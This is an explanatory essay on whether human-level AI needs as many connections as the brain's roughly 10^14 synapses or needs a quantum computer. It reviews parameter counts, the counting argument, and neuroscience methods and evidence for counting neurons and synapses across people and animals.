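# Does human-level AI need as many connections as the brain, and does it need a quantum computer?

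## The claims and the quantities they compare

An artificial neural network is a computer program modeled on the brain's basic structure. Both have many simple units joined by connections whose strengths change with learning, so people compare them by size. The human brain has on the order of 10^14 (100 trillion) synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell influences another. The largest AI models whose makers publish their size have on the order of 10^12 (1 trillion) parameters, adjustable numbers, most of which set the strengths of the model's connections.

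The difference raises three questions. Does AI have to close the gap to reach human level, which roughly means being able to do the intellectual work that people do? Do a network's design and the way it learns matter more than how many connections it has? And can ordinary computers achieve human-level AI, or does it require a quantum computer, which uses quantum states to compute?

Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, a mathematician's essay on AI and his profession, gives the brain roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and the largest networks roughly 10^11 to 10^12 parameters, and calls such comparisons crude. By these figures, the brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many synapses as the largest networks have parameters. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is slightly above the range for networks, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Xinhua's *China reshapes global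 AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model in the world, meaning the largest whose parameters anyone may download. Makers of closed models often don't disclose their parameter counts, so a larger model may well exist.

### Neurons, synapses, units and parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a fibre to the neurons it connects to. The connections are called synapses. At most of them, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect varies from synapse to synapse and changes with experience, and most neuroscientists think the brain stores much of what it learns in these changes.

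The unit of an artificial network is much simpler. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the constant b are parameters, so a unit with 1,000 inputs has 1,001 parameters. According to the University of New Mexico's teaching material, about half the parameters in a typical mid-sized language model are in layers of such units. About 38 percent are in the attention layers, which carry information from one word of a text to another, and most of the rest form a table that turns words into lists of numbers.

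These numbers start out random, and training changes them. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its main task in training is to predict the next one. After each batch of predictions, the training program measures the error L, works out how L would change if each parameter w went up slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L. The new value is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and as Mordecki points out, it rests on the chain rule of university calculus. Developers repeat the step over about 10^13 tokens. Mordecki estimates that a person meets 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood. The model therefore gets more text than a person does, and this gap is much wider than the one in connections, where the brain has more.

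Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, arithmetic operations on real numbers, and computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) counts two FLOP per parameter each time a model runs. Many large models skip most of this work. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network picks a few groups of units ("experts") for each token and leaves the others idle. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 routed experts at a time, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It has 104 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for a single token, and so needs about 200 billion FLOP per token. The idle parameters still take up memory and hold knowledge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, for an older model of the same kind, that the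 amount of computing depends on the active parameters, while storage capacity depends on the total.

Compared with 10^14 synapses, Kimi K3 has about 36 times fewer parameters in total and nearly a thousand times fewer active ones. Comparing totals seems fairer, since most synapses are idle at any moment too. *More than MACs* (2025) uses an average of 0.7 spikes per second for neurons in the human brain.

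A parameter is like a synapse in the main respect, because each sets how strongly one element affects another and changes with learning. They differ in several other ways, some of which favour the machine. An artificial network can use one parameter for many connections, while a brain needs a separate synapse wherever one neuron meets another. A network for images applies the same small set of weights to every part of the picture, and a language model applies the same weights to every token of a text. Attention layers also compute afresh, for each text, how strongly one word should influence another, so no single parameter holds that strength.

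Other differences favour the brain. A weight multiplies its input the same way every time, but the effect of a synapse depends on timing, including how recently it last carried a spike and what else reaches the cell within a few thousandths of a second. Synapses also use different transmitters, and substances such as dopamine change how whole groups of them respond and learn. Describing one synapse may therefore take several numbers. Brains also grow new synapses and remove old ones, so the wiring itself can store something learned, whereas the designers of an artificial network usually decide before training which units connect. People use the convention of one parameter per synapse because they lack a better one.

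### The counting argument

The inference from the brain's size to the size that AI needs has a clear recent statement in a paper on computer hardware. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, call it the "biology counting argument". Human brains have roughly 10^14 synapses, and biological neurons behave in far more complex ways than artificial ones. It is therefore reasonable, in their view, to suppose that human-level intelligence may take 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21. Written out in full, the argument runs:

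1. Human intelligence depends on a network of about 10^14 synapses.
2. A synapse, together with the cell it belongs to, does at least as much as one parameter.
3. No network with far fewer connections could do the same work.
4. Therefore human-level AI needs at least about 10^14 parameters, and more if a synapse is worth more than one.

Wright and colleagues give reasons for the count and for the complexity of neurons, but they do not argue that a smaller network would fail, and their conclusion does not follow without that premise. Human brains prove that 10^14 synapses can be enough in one design, which evolved, has to grow from a single cell, and runs a body as well as thinking. They do not show how many synapses another design would need.

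They acknowledge that their reasoning is loose. Their range spans a factor of a million, and they say they do not know whether future AI will need such models. The argument also supports their proposal to build neural networks directly into blocks of glass or other materials, since a need for enormous models would be a reason to do so. The larger figures are far beyond present hardware. A model with 10^18 parameters would fill an exabyte of memory at one byte each, and reading it through once at a terabit per second would take about 90 days. But they estimate that today's largest networks are at least a million times bigger than those of the late 1990s.

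Forecasters used the brain's hardware to predict AI progress long before language models existed. Dettmers (2015) recounts that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computing power comparable to the brain's by 2020 and strong AI, meaning AI at or above the human level, by 2030. Kurzweil allowed the ten years in between for software, which he thought was as important as the hardware but couldn't be developed until fast enough machines existed.

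*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* recommends today's AI models over the brain as a guide to what a mind requires, because future systems will probably be more like these models than like brains, and because even small language models already do things that no animal except a human can do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and infers from the gap that the machines' way of learning may be better than the brain's.

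### A language model and a cat

In February 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used a count of synapses to argue nearly the opposite of the counting argument. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes his reasoning from the *Observer*. A house cat has about 800 million neurons with about 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion synapses. OpenAI's GPT-4, according to unconfirmed reports, consisted of eight networks of 220 billion parameters each, or about 1.76 trillion parameters. The two counts are close, but LeCun argued that a cat remembers, understands its physical surroundings and plans complex actions much better than the largest language models of the time. He concluded that the field was missing "something conceptually big".

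The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, objected that a synapse with its surrounding cell is far more complicated than a parameter. If so, the cat has the bigger network, and the model's failure is less puzzling. Readers pointed out that most of a cat's brain handles movement, vision, hearing and the upkeep of a body. That leaves fewer synapses for the remembering and planning that LeCun had in mind, which makes the model's failure more puzzling, but it also means that the two networks do different jobs. Liberman added that "smart" can mean many things, and that cats cannot summarize the news.

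The cat and the model also learned from different kinds of data. LeCun makes a similar point about children. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports his estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by eye, in 16,000 waking hours, as the largest language models get from text. A model trained only on text might handle the physical world poorly whatever its structure. So the comparison is good evidence that equal counts need not bring equal abilities, in either direction, but much weaker evidence about what causes the difference.

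### Sufficient, necessary, or most important

People who say that size matters may mean that having as many connections as the brain is sufficient for human-level ability, that it is necessary, or that the number of connections is the main factor in how able a network is. Evidence against one of these claims doesn't necessarily refute the others. For example, if a network had as many connections as the brain but lacked human-level ability, that number would not be sufficient, but it could still be necessary.

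Hardly anyone claims that having as many connections as the brain is sufficient by itself, since a network of 10^14 random weights would do nothing useful. Defenders of sufficiency mean that a brain-sized network would be enough given a reasonable design and good training. If such a network still fell well short of people, that would be evidence against their claim. LeCun's cat is a case of this kind at a hundredth of the scale, though he would deny that the design was reasonable. Research on computing power often concerns sufficiency too. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how much would be sufficient. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the study, he judges it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. This is an estimate of speed, not the number of connections, and it leaves open whether much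 less would be enough.

The counting argument depends on the claim that at least about 10^14 connections are necessary for human-level AI. One clear case of an AI system or a person with far fewer connections and the full range of human abilities would refute that claim, but it is hard to agree on what qualifies. A small model that outperforms most mathematicians but cannot keep track of objects in a kitchen refutes the claim for mathematics and leaves it open for other abilities. The cat example has no bearing on whether the connections are necessary, because a network can have both too few connections and a poor design.

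Whether the number of connections is the main factor in a network's ability is a question of degree. Answering it requires comparing how much ability varies among networks that differ only in size with how much it varies among networks of equal size that differ in structure, data or training. If redesigning a network without changing its size regularly improved ability as much as a tenfold increase in parameters, it would be hard to keep calling the number of connections the main factor.

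### The case for structure

Structure means a network's wiring, its kinds of unit and its depth. LeCun holds that structure and the method of learning matter more than size, and that human-level AI needs "a totally different kind of technology", in the words of The Independent's *'Godfather of AI' explains why today's artificial intelligence 'sucks'*. His candidate is the joint embedding predictive architecture. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes one such system, V-JEPA 2, which is trained mostly on video, with a small amount of robot data, and is meant to predict and plan in the physical world.

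Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a narrower, more testable version of this claim in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. They argue that, at a fixed computing budget per token, a model's abilities depend on how it accesses what it has already read. Attention layers keep an entry for every past token and can look up any of them exactly, but the storage they need grows with the text. The rival state-space models compress everything into a memory of fixed size and lose detail. In one experiment, a small network with a memory of 64 numbers got 99.4 percent of exact look-ups wrong, and after they added a single attention layer it got none wrong. They note that the extra layer also added storage, so the two versions did not have equal budgets. Their argument also excludes models that write out their reasoning or use tools, as most leading models now do. They claim that structure can be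 decisive, but not that it is decisive for any particular kind of work.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) makes a weaker claim. It recommends that designers borrow from what makes biological brains efficient. It accepts that language models match or beat people on many language tasks, but notes that small changes to a task can disrupt the models' performance where people would carry on.

Companies that build large models tend to pursue both size and structure. "More parameters mean a higher ceiling for its capabilities", Moonshot AI said of Kimi K3 in People's Daily's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026). This claim is modest because it concerns only the model's upper limit, and most advocates of structure could accept it. Xinhua reports that the company also credits a new architecture and better training with a 250 percent gain in computing efficiency.

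### The quantum claims

An ordinary, or classical, computer works with bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can also be in a superposition, a state that combines 0 and 1. Measuring a qubit in a superposition gives either 0 or 1, each with a definite probability. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence, and engineers who build quantum computers put much of their effort into delaying it.

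The claim that AI needs such a machine comes in three versions:

- The brain is itself a quantum computer, and so no classical computer can match it.
- The brain may not compute with superpositions, but its chemistry obeys quantum mechanics and is too complex for classical computers to simulate.
- Whatever the brain does, a network of its size is out of reach of classical machines.

The Next Web reported that some people think our minds are quantum computers, and concluded that deep learning would need a serious hardware upgrade if they are right. An article from the Association for Psychological Science comes close to claiming that human-level AI needs as many connections as the brain. It compares the brain's 10^15 synapses with the 54 billion transistors in a powerful graphics chip and concludes that hardware is still many orders of magnitude short of the brain. But a transistor is a poor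 counterpart to a synapse, because a chip stores parameters in memory and reuses the same circuits to process one after another, many millions of times a second.

Few people openly argue that human-level AI needs a quantum computer. The person who started the online discussion *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* had heard the claim only from interested amateurs. The replies named one advocate, David Pearce, who holds that classical machines can never efficiently do tasks that depend on binding separate perceptions into one. The head of IonQ, a company that makes quantum computers, expects strong AI to be quantum AI, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO* (2020). Despite his commercial interest, he conceded that it was a little early to tell for machine learning. Expecting quantum computers to help AI is also a weaker position than saying that AI needs them.

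As one commenter notes in the same online discussion, a classical computer can simulate a quantum computer, but the slowdown grows exponentially with the number of qubits. For anyone who accepts standard quantum theory, "cannot" in the quantum claims therefore has to mean "cannot in any practical amount of time or memory".

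## Counts of neurons and synapses in people and other animals

The counting argument starts from an estimate of 10^14 synapses, which is based on very few brains. Nobody can count every synapse in a human brain, so anatomists count a small sample and scale it up. The total therefore depends on how they choose the sample and what they multiply it by.

### How anatomists count

Stereology, the older of the two standard methods for counting cells, uses thin sections of preserved tissue. Its main difficulty is double counting. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* explains that a cell nucleus lying across a cut appears in both neighbouring sections, and that the error grows with the size of the nucleus relative to the thickness of the section. Anatomists usually correct for this with the disector, a method in which they compare two planes a known distance apart and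 count only the objects that appear in one plane and not in the other. Each object has one top edge, so it is counted once, whatever its size or shape.

This gives a density, the number of objects per cubic millimetre. To get a total, the anatomist multiplies the density by the volume of the structure, estimated by laying a grid of points over evenly spaced slices and counting the points that land on tissue. Density alone can mislead. *Total Number Is Important* describes a count in one part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, where patients with schizophrenia had 40 percent fewer neurons than other people. Earlier studies had shown no difference because they measured only density, which need not fall when a structure shrinks as it loses cells.

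Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a faster method, the isotropic fractionator, in 2005. The anatomist dissolves a piece of brain in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, shakes the liquid to spread them evenly, and counts the nuclei in a few drops under a microscope. Each cell has one nucleus, so the count per millilitre times the volume of liquid gives the number of cells. An antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, then shows what share of the cells are neurons. Counts from repeated samples of the same liquid typically vary by 10 percent or less, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*.

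That 10 percent covers only the last step. Breaking up the tissue can also destroy nuclei and lower the count, according to *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*. Stereologists rely on a few sections, which may not represent a large and uneven structure. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* compared both methods and a third on the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee, and found that they agreed.

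The fractionator can't count synapses, because the detergent destroys them. Most synapses are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, so counting them reliably takes an electron microscope. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) used one on about a cubic millimetre of cortex. Surgeons had removed the tissue from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The researchers cut the sample into 5,019 sections, photographed each one, and trained software to trace the cells and mark the synapses. The images fill 1.4 million gigabytes.

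The software marked about 150 million synapses. The team checked a selection of nerve fibres by hand and found that the software had missed 11 percent of the excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and 35 percent of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. About 3 percent of its marks were false. Correcting for these errors gave a total of about 153 million.

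### From a density to 10^14 synapses

In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), Tang and colleagues directly estimated the number of synapses in the whole neocortex. Using the brains of five young men from autopsies, they measured the volume of four regions of neocortex, found the density of synapses in each with the disector method under an electron microscope, and multiplied density by volume. The average total was 164 trillion, with a standard deviation of about 28 trillion. To test whether synapses decay between death and preservation, the team also left the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs for two days. The density fell by 3.9 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

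*Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg et al., 2003) gives a rounder figure, 1.5 × 10^14. The paper reviews stereological work, so this figure is probably rounded from the same evidence and doesn't independently confirm it.

The arithmetic is simple to reconstruct. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, report average volumes for the four lobes of men's neocortex that add up to 514 cubic centimetres. Tang's total then implies about 320 million synapses per cubic millimetre:

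514,000 mm³ × 3.2 × 10^8 synapses per mm³ ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 synapses

The density of synapses is less certain than the volume. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports an average of 410 million synapses per cubic millimetre in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, and cites 490 million for one layer of the temporal lobe. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, which describes a computer simulation, assumes 660 million throughout. Multiplied by the same volume of 514 cubic centimetres, these densities give totals of about 211, 252 and 339 trillion synapses.

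| Source of the density | Synapses per mm³ | Implied total for the neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Shapson-Coe and colleagues, corrected count | 1.5 × 10^8 | 0.7 × 10^14 |
| Tang and colleagues, implied by their total | 3.2 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Entorhinal cortex | 4.1 × 10^8 | 2.1 × 10^14 |
| One layer of the temporal lobe | 4.9 × 10^8 | 2.5 × 10^14 |
| Assumption in the simulation | 6.6 × 10^8 | 3.4 × 10^14 |

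The lowest figure is low at least partly because Shapson-Coe's sample runs right through the cortex into the white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres and has few synapses. Tissue also shrinks when technicians preserve it. Shrinkage of 10 percent in each direction raises the density by 37 percent, so multiplying that density by the volume of a fresh brain gives too high a total. Some published densities are wrong. For example, BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes "about a trillion synapses per cubic centimeter", which is three times what its own total of 1.5 × 10^14 allows for a neocortex of the measured size.

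There is much less evidence about synapses in the rest of the brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* extrapolates from the neocortex, which makes up about 80 percent of the brain's volume and uses about 44 percent of its energy. If the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, and if it is proportional to energy use, about 2.3 times as many. An estimate of 1.4 × 10^14 synapses for the neocortex therefore gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain.

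Two findings favour the lower end of that range. *A single-synapse resolution survey of PSD95-positive synapses in twenty human brain regions* counted clusters of a protein that marks excitatory synapses. The clusters were densest in the neocortex and the hippocampal formation, and their density was 8.3 times higher in the densest region than in the sparsest, which was in the brainstem. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds most of the brain's neurons, but nearly all of these are tiny granule cells that receive only a few synapses each. Its large Purkinje cells receive up to 200,000 each, but Walløe and colleagues estimate that there are 28 million of them, so together they would receive at most 5.6 trillion synapses, about 3 percent of Tang's total for the neocortex.

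Figures near 10^15 have weaker support. AI Impacts found a figure of 7 × 10^14 on Wikipedia, which had multiplied 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each. The article Wikipedia cited gives 7,000 as the average for the 20 billion neurons of the neocortex, which comes to 1.4 × 10^14 synapses there. Another website gave a range up to 10^15 without a source, and some figures of that size are for small children, who have more synapses than adults. By AI Impacts' own range, an adult brain has 64 to 114 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters.

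### Eighty-six billion neurons

Neurons are easier to count than synapses, yet the standard figure for them is also less certain than it looks. Textbooks long gave 100 billion, a number with no clear origin. Since 2009, most have given 86 billion, from a study by Herculano-Houzel's group that used the isotropic fractionator. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, a mathematician's reanalysis, points out that this study examined four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. Their average was 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With so few brains, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average man is wide:

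86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion

This interval runs from 73 to 99 billion neurons. The only other whole-brain count that Goriely found, by Lent's group, used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. It gave an average of 67.3 billion and an interval from about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely combined the two intervals into an overall range of 61 to 99 billion. That range is based on two small groups, so a larger sample could fall outside it.

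The highest neuron count among the women is 72 billion and the lowest among the men is about 79 billion, so the two ranges do not overlap. Goriely considers several explanations and finds none satisfactory. The men's brains were heavier, and scaling the women's average in proportion to weight would raise it to 78.6 billion. But among the women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The second-lightest brain had the most and the second-heaviest the fewest. Age might contribute, though researchers now think that the cortex loses few neurons in normal ageing. The laboratories may also have dissected and processed the tissue differently.

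Stereological counts widen the disagreement. Walløe and colleagues cite a count of 109 billion granule cells in the cerebella of 19 men, more than either fractionator study found in the entire brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) lists four studies of the cerebral cortex, with averages of 10.2, 16.3, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. The lowest average comes from one of the larger samples, with 43 brains, so small samples alone don't explain the spread. Individuals also differ by a factor of about two within each of the three larger studies.

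An error of this size hardly affects the comparison with AI models, where the gap is a factor of about 100. But it is a serious problem for explaining how species or people differ by counting their neurons, because the differences in neuron count are often no larger than the disagreements between laboratories.

### Elephants, whales and crows

The number of neurons in the whole brain does not determine ability, or elephants would be far ahead of us. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the dissolved brain of one adult male African elephant contained 257 billion neurons, three times the usual human figure. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum. The cerebral cortex was more than twice as heavy as the human one but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the 16.3 billion counted in people with the same method.

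Herculano-Houzel holds that neurons are the basic information-processing units of the brain, and that the absolute number of them in the cerebral cortex best explains a species' abilities. Brain size is a poor substitute for this count because neuron density varies widely between orders of mammals. Human cortical grey matter has about 21,000 neurons per milligram, while an elephant's has about 3,700. Her view can explain what brain weight cannot, namely why people outperform animals with much larger brains and why some animals with small brains do surprisingly well.

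One objection to her hypothesis is that she had to change it to fit the elephant. She originally counted neurons in both the cortex and the cerebellum, but the elephant has three times as many of these as a person. After the elephant count, she and her colleagues suggested that its extra cerebellar neurons handle the trunk or very low-pitched calls, and they counted only the cortex. This explanation is plausible, since the elephant has 45 cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, while other mammals average about four. But the revised hypothesis still needs testing on other animals.

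Whales and their relatives are the natural test, and the results are awkward. The table compares their stereological counts, which Walløe and colleagues compiled, with the elephant's.

| Species | Brain weight | Cortical neurons | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,250–1,400 g | 19–23 billion | Stereology |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion | Fractionator |
| Minke whale | 2,140 g | 13 billion | Stereology |
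| Harbour porpoise | 413 g | 15 billion | Stereology |
| Harp seal | 215 g | 6.0 billion | Stereology |
| Rhesus monkey | 80–100 g | 2.8 billion | Stereology |

The porpoise has more cortical neurons than the minke whale, whose brain is five times as heavy. It also has about twice as many as a chimpanzee, for which Pittella gives 7.4 billion from a single female. The long-finned pilot whale is even harder to reconcile with Herculano-Houzel's account. Mortensen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that its neocortex has about 37 billion neurons, nearly twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel's defenders can question whether stereology works well on such large cortices with low neuron density, since a small error in density becomes a large error in the total. They can also argue that we know too little about what pilot whales can do, because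 an animal without hands has few ways to show that it can plan or use tools. If the count is right, though, having more cortical neurons than a person is not sufficient for human abilities.

Birds have no neocortex and use another part of the forebrain, the pallium, for much of the same work. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, notes that crows and their relatives show sophisticated behaviour with brains of 6 to 15 grams. Part of the explanation is that parrots and songbirds have, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight, and the largest parrots and crows have as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys (Olkowicz and colleagues, 2016, *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*). This supports Herculano-Houzel's emphasis on neuron counts over brain size. Birds also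 evolved similar abilities with a very different brain layout, which makes it harder to treat the human cortex as the only possible design.

*Homo floresiensis*, an extinct member of the human family, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. Its brain was around 430 cubic centimetres, no bigger than a great ape's. Mahon credits it with sophisticated tools and perhaps navigation. If that is right, a brain less than a third the size of ours supported abilities that no living ape has. Its neuron count is unknown, because fossils don't preserve neurons.

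These comparisons are of neurons, but the counting argument is about synapses, and the two counts can rank species differently. The elephant's cortical neurons are on average 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals, and large neurons have room for more synapses. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues measured 677 cubic centimetres of cortical grey matter in their elephant, compared with 514 in men. If the elephant's grey matter held synapses at the density that Tang's total implies for people, it would have about 2.2 × 10^14 synapses, a third more than people have. That density is an assumption, but elephants might have more cortical synapses than people even though people clearly have more cortical neurons.

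### Brain volume and IQ

Comparisons between people avoid most of the differences in brain design that complicate comparisons between species. Walløe and colleagues report that newborns have about 20 billion neocortical neurons, much the same as adults, although the brain at birth weighs less than a third of its adult weight. A full set of neurons is plainly not enough for adult intelligence, which also takes growth, wiring and experience.

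Researchers studying adults mostly compare brain volume with intelligence test scores. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor accounts for about 40 percent of the differences in scores (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*). A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

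The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) on healthy men found a correlation between brain volume and intelligence of r = 0.51, which explains about a quarter of the variance. Later studies found much weaker correlations. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found r = 0.24, or about 6 percent of the variance. They repeated the analysis many times, varying which studies they included and how they combined them, because these choices affect the result. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, or 1 to 14 percent of the variance, and three quarters of the reasonable analyses gave no more than 0.26. They also found signs that researchers had reported strong results more readily than weak ones, which would make the true correlation somewhat lower.

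A single large sample avoids some of these problems. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used scans and four cognitive tests from a British health study of people aged 44 to 81. After adjustment for age and sex, the correlation between brain volume and general intelligence was 0.276 (95 percent interval 0.252 to 0.300), so brain volume accounted for 7.6 percent of the variance. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score about four points higher on average. Knowing a person's brain volume would reduce the typical error in guessing their score only from 15 points to 14.4.

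So the relation is real, replicable and small. However, Cox and colleagues say it is uncertain whether brain volume is a good proxy for the number of neurons, and the data from Goriely's five women don't suggest that it is. A larger brain may have more neurons, larger neurons, more supporting cells or more insulation around its fibres.

Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations. If brain volume predicted intelligence between the sexes as it does within each sex, men would score nearly six IQ points higher on average, but the studies that Cox and colleagues cite find little or no difference in average intelligence. Either volume is only a marker of something else, or other features of women's brains make up for their smaller volume.

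Cox and colleagues did better by combining several measures. Their model used the volume of grey and white matter and the condition of the white matter's fibres, and it accounted for 13.6 percent of the variance in intelligence among older participants but only 5.4 percent among the middle-aged. This difference suggests that the scans partly reflect how well a brain has aged, which has little to do with how many connections a healthy brain needs.

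### Sparse dendrites or large ones

Neurons receive most of their synapses on dendrites, the branches that grow from the cell body. Two 2018 studies on whether dendrites are related to intelligence seem to contradict each other.

*Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter* (Genç, Fraenz and colleagues, 2018) reports scans of 259 healthy adults aged 18 to 40, made with diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water in tissue. Water inside a thin branch of a neuron moves mostly along it, while water outside moves more freely. A mathematical model uses this difference to estimate how much of each small block of tissue is branches, and how widely their directions vary. People who scored higher on a test of abstract patterns tended to have a lower density of branches (r = −0.13) and less variation in direction (r = −0.21). Genç and colleagues conclude that intelligent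 brains have sparse, efficient wiring.

For *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (2018), Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues studied living tissue that surgeons had removed from the temporal lobe while treating epilepsy or tumours. They filled 72 neurons from 25 patients with dye and reconstructed the dendrites. Patients with higher IQs tended to have longer dendrites (r = 0.51) with more branch points. In computer models of these cells, longer dendrites produced faster electrical spikes, and the largest neurons could follow inputs that changed 400 to 500 times a second, compared with about 200 for small ones. Goriounova and colleagues suggest that large neurons therefore pass on more information.

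Both results could be true. Genç and colleagues measured the share of tissue that branches fill, while Goriounova and colleagues measured the length of dendrites in individual cells. If a thicker cortex has larger neurons spaced further apart, each cell can have longer dendrites while the branches fill less of each cubic millimetre. Goriounova and colleagues did find longer dendrites in patients with a thicker temporal cortex. The scans also can't separate dendrites from axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, and they average over every kind of cell. The reconstructions cover only pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory type, in the upper and middle layers of one part of the temporal lobe.

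The samples differ just as much. Genç's participants were healthy and young. The 46 patients in Goriounova's full dataset had an average IQ of about 90, with scores from 62 to 125, and 41 of them were taking drugs for epilepsy. A long illness could both stunt dendrites and lower test scores, creating a correlation without any direct link. Goriounova and colleagues took tissue from outside the diseased area and found no relation between the patients' disease history and their scores or cells. But a check with 25 patients is weak. The main result is also imprecise, since the 95 percent interval around r = 0.51 runs from about 0.14 to 0.75 and the median patient contributed two neurons.

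Genç's correlations are smaller but better tested. The team repeated the analysis on 498 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study, and again found negative correlations, of −0.10 for density and −0.15 for variation in direction, or about 1 and 2 percent of the variance. The replication was incomplete, because when the team controlled for the other brain measures, both markers predicted scores in the first sample but only density did in the second. The surgical study has no comparable second sample. For now, the measured correlation with sparse wiring is more secure, but it depends on a model of how water moves, whereas Goriounova and colleagues saw the dendrites directly.

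Neither study counted synapses. Longer dendrites probably carry more synapses, and a lower density of branches may mean fewer synapses per cubic millimetre. But Genç and colleagues found that higher scorers tended to have a larger cortex (r = 0.20 in the first sample and 0.19 in the second), so their total number of synapses could be higher or lower.

### What the correlations cannot show

A correlation between brain volume and test scores does not show that a larger brain makes a person more able, because the same genes, or good nutrition and health in childhood, could affect both. Deary and colleagues reviewed a decade of work on genes and brain scans and concluded that researchers still cannot explain the mechanism.

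Test scores also rank people against other people. They have no zero point and no unit that applies to a porpoise or a language model, so nobody can use them to work out how much ability a given number of synapses provides.

The weak correlation is also poor evidence against the counting argument. The number of cortical neurons in healthy adults varies by a factor of about two. In such a narrow range, differences in health, schooling and wiring can easily hide the effect of neuron count, even if a hundredfold reduction would be disastrous.

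## How many of its connections the brain uses for thinking

The counting argument assumes that human intelligence needs all of the brain's synapses. If many of them contribute nothing to thinking, the number of connections an artificial network has to match would be lower than 10^14. But "using" a synapse can mean four things. The synapse may be present, so that an anatomist would count it. It may be able to transmit, so that a spike in one neuron changes the voltage of the next. It may be active, carrying a spike at that moment. Or it may be needed for some ability, which the person would lack without that synapse or a substitute.

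A synapse can be in use in one of these senses and not in another. The synapses that hold a woman's knowledge of French may be quiet while she cooks, but she needs them to speak French. The opposite happens after hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons disconnect one cerebral hemisphere (half of the large upper part of the brain) from the rest of the nervous system but leave much of it in the skull with its blood supply. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after this operation, eight of whom had a disconnected hemisphere intact enough to analyse. Activity in parts of that hemisphere's default-mode network, a set of regions linked to daydreaming and remembering, still rose and fell together, as it does in healthy people. Synapses in such a hemisphere are present and probably still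 carry spikes, but nothing the person says or does depends on them.

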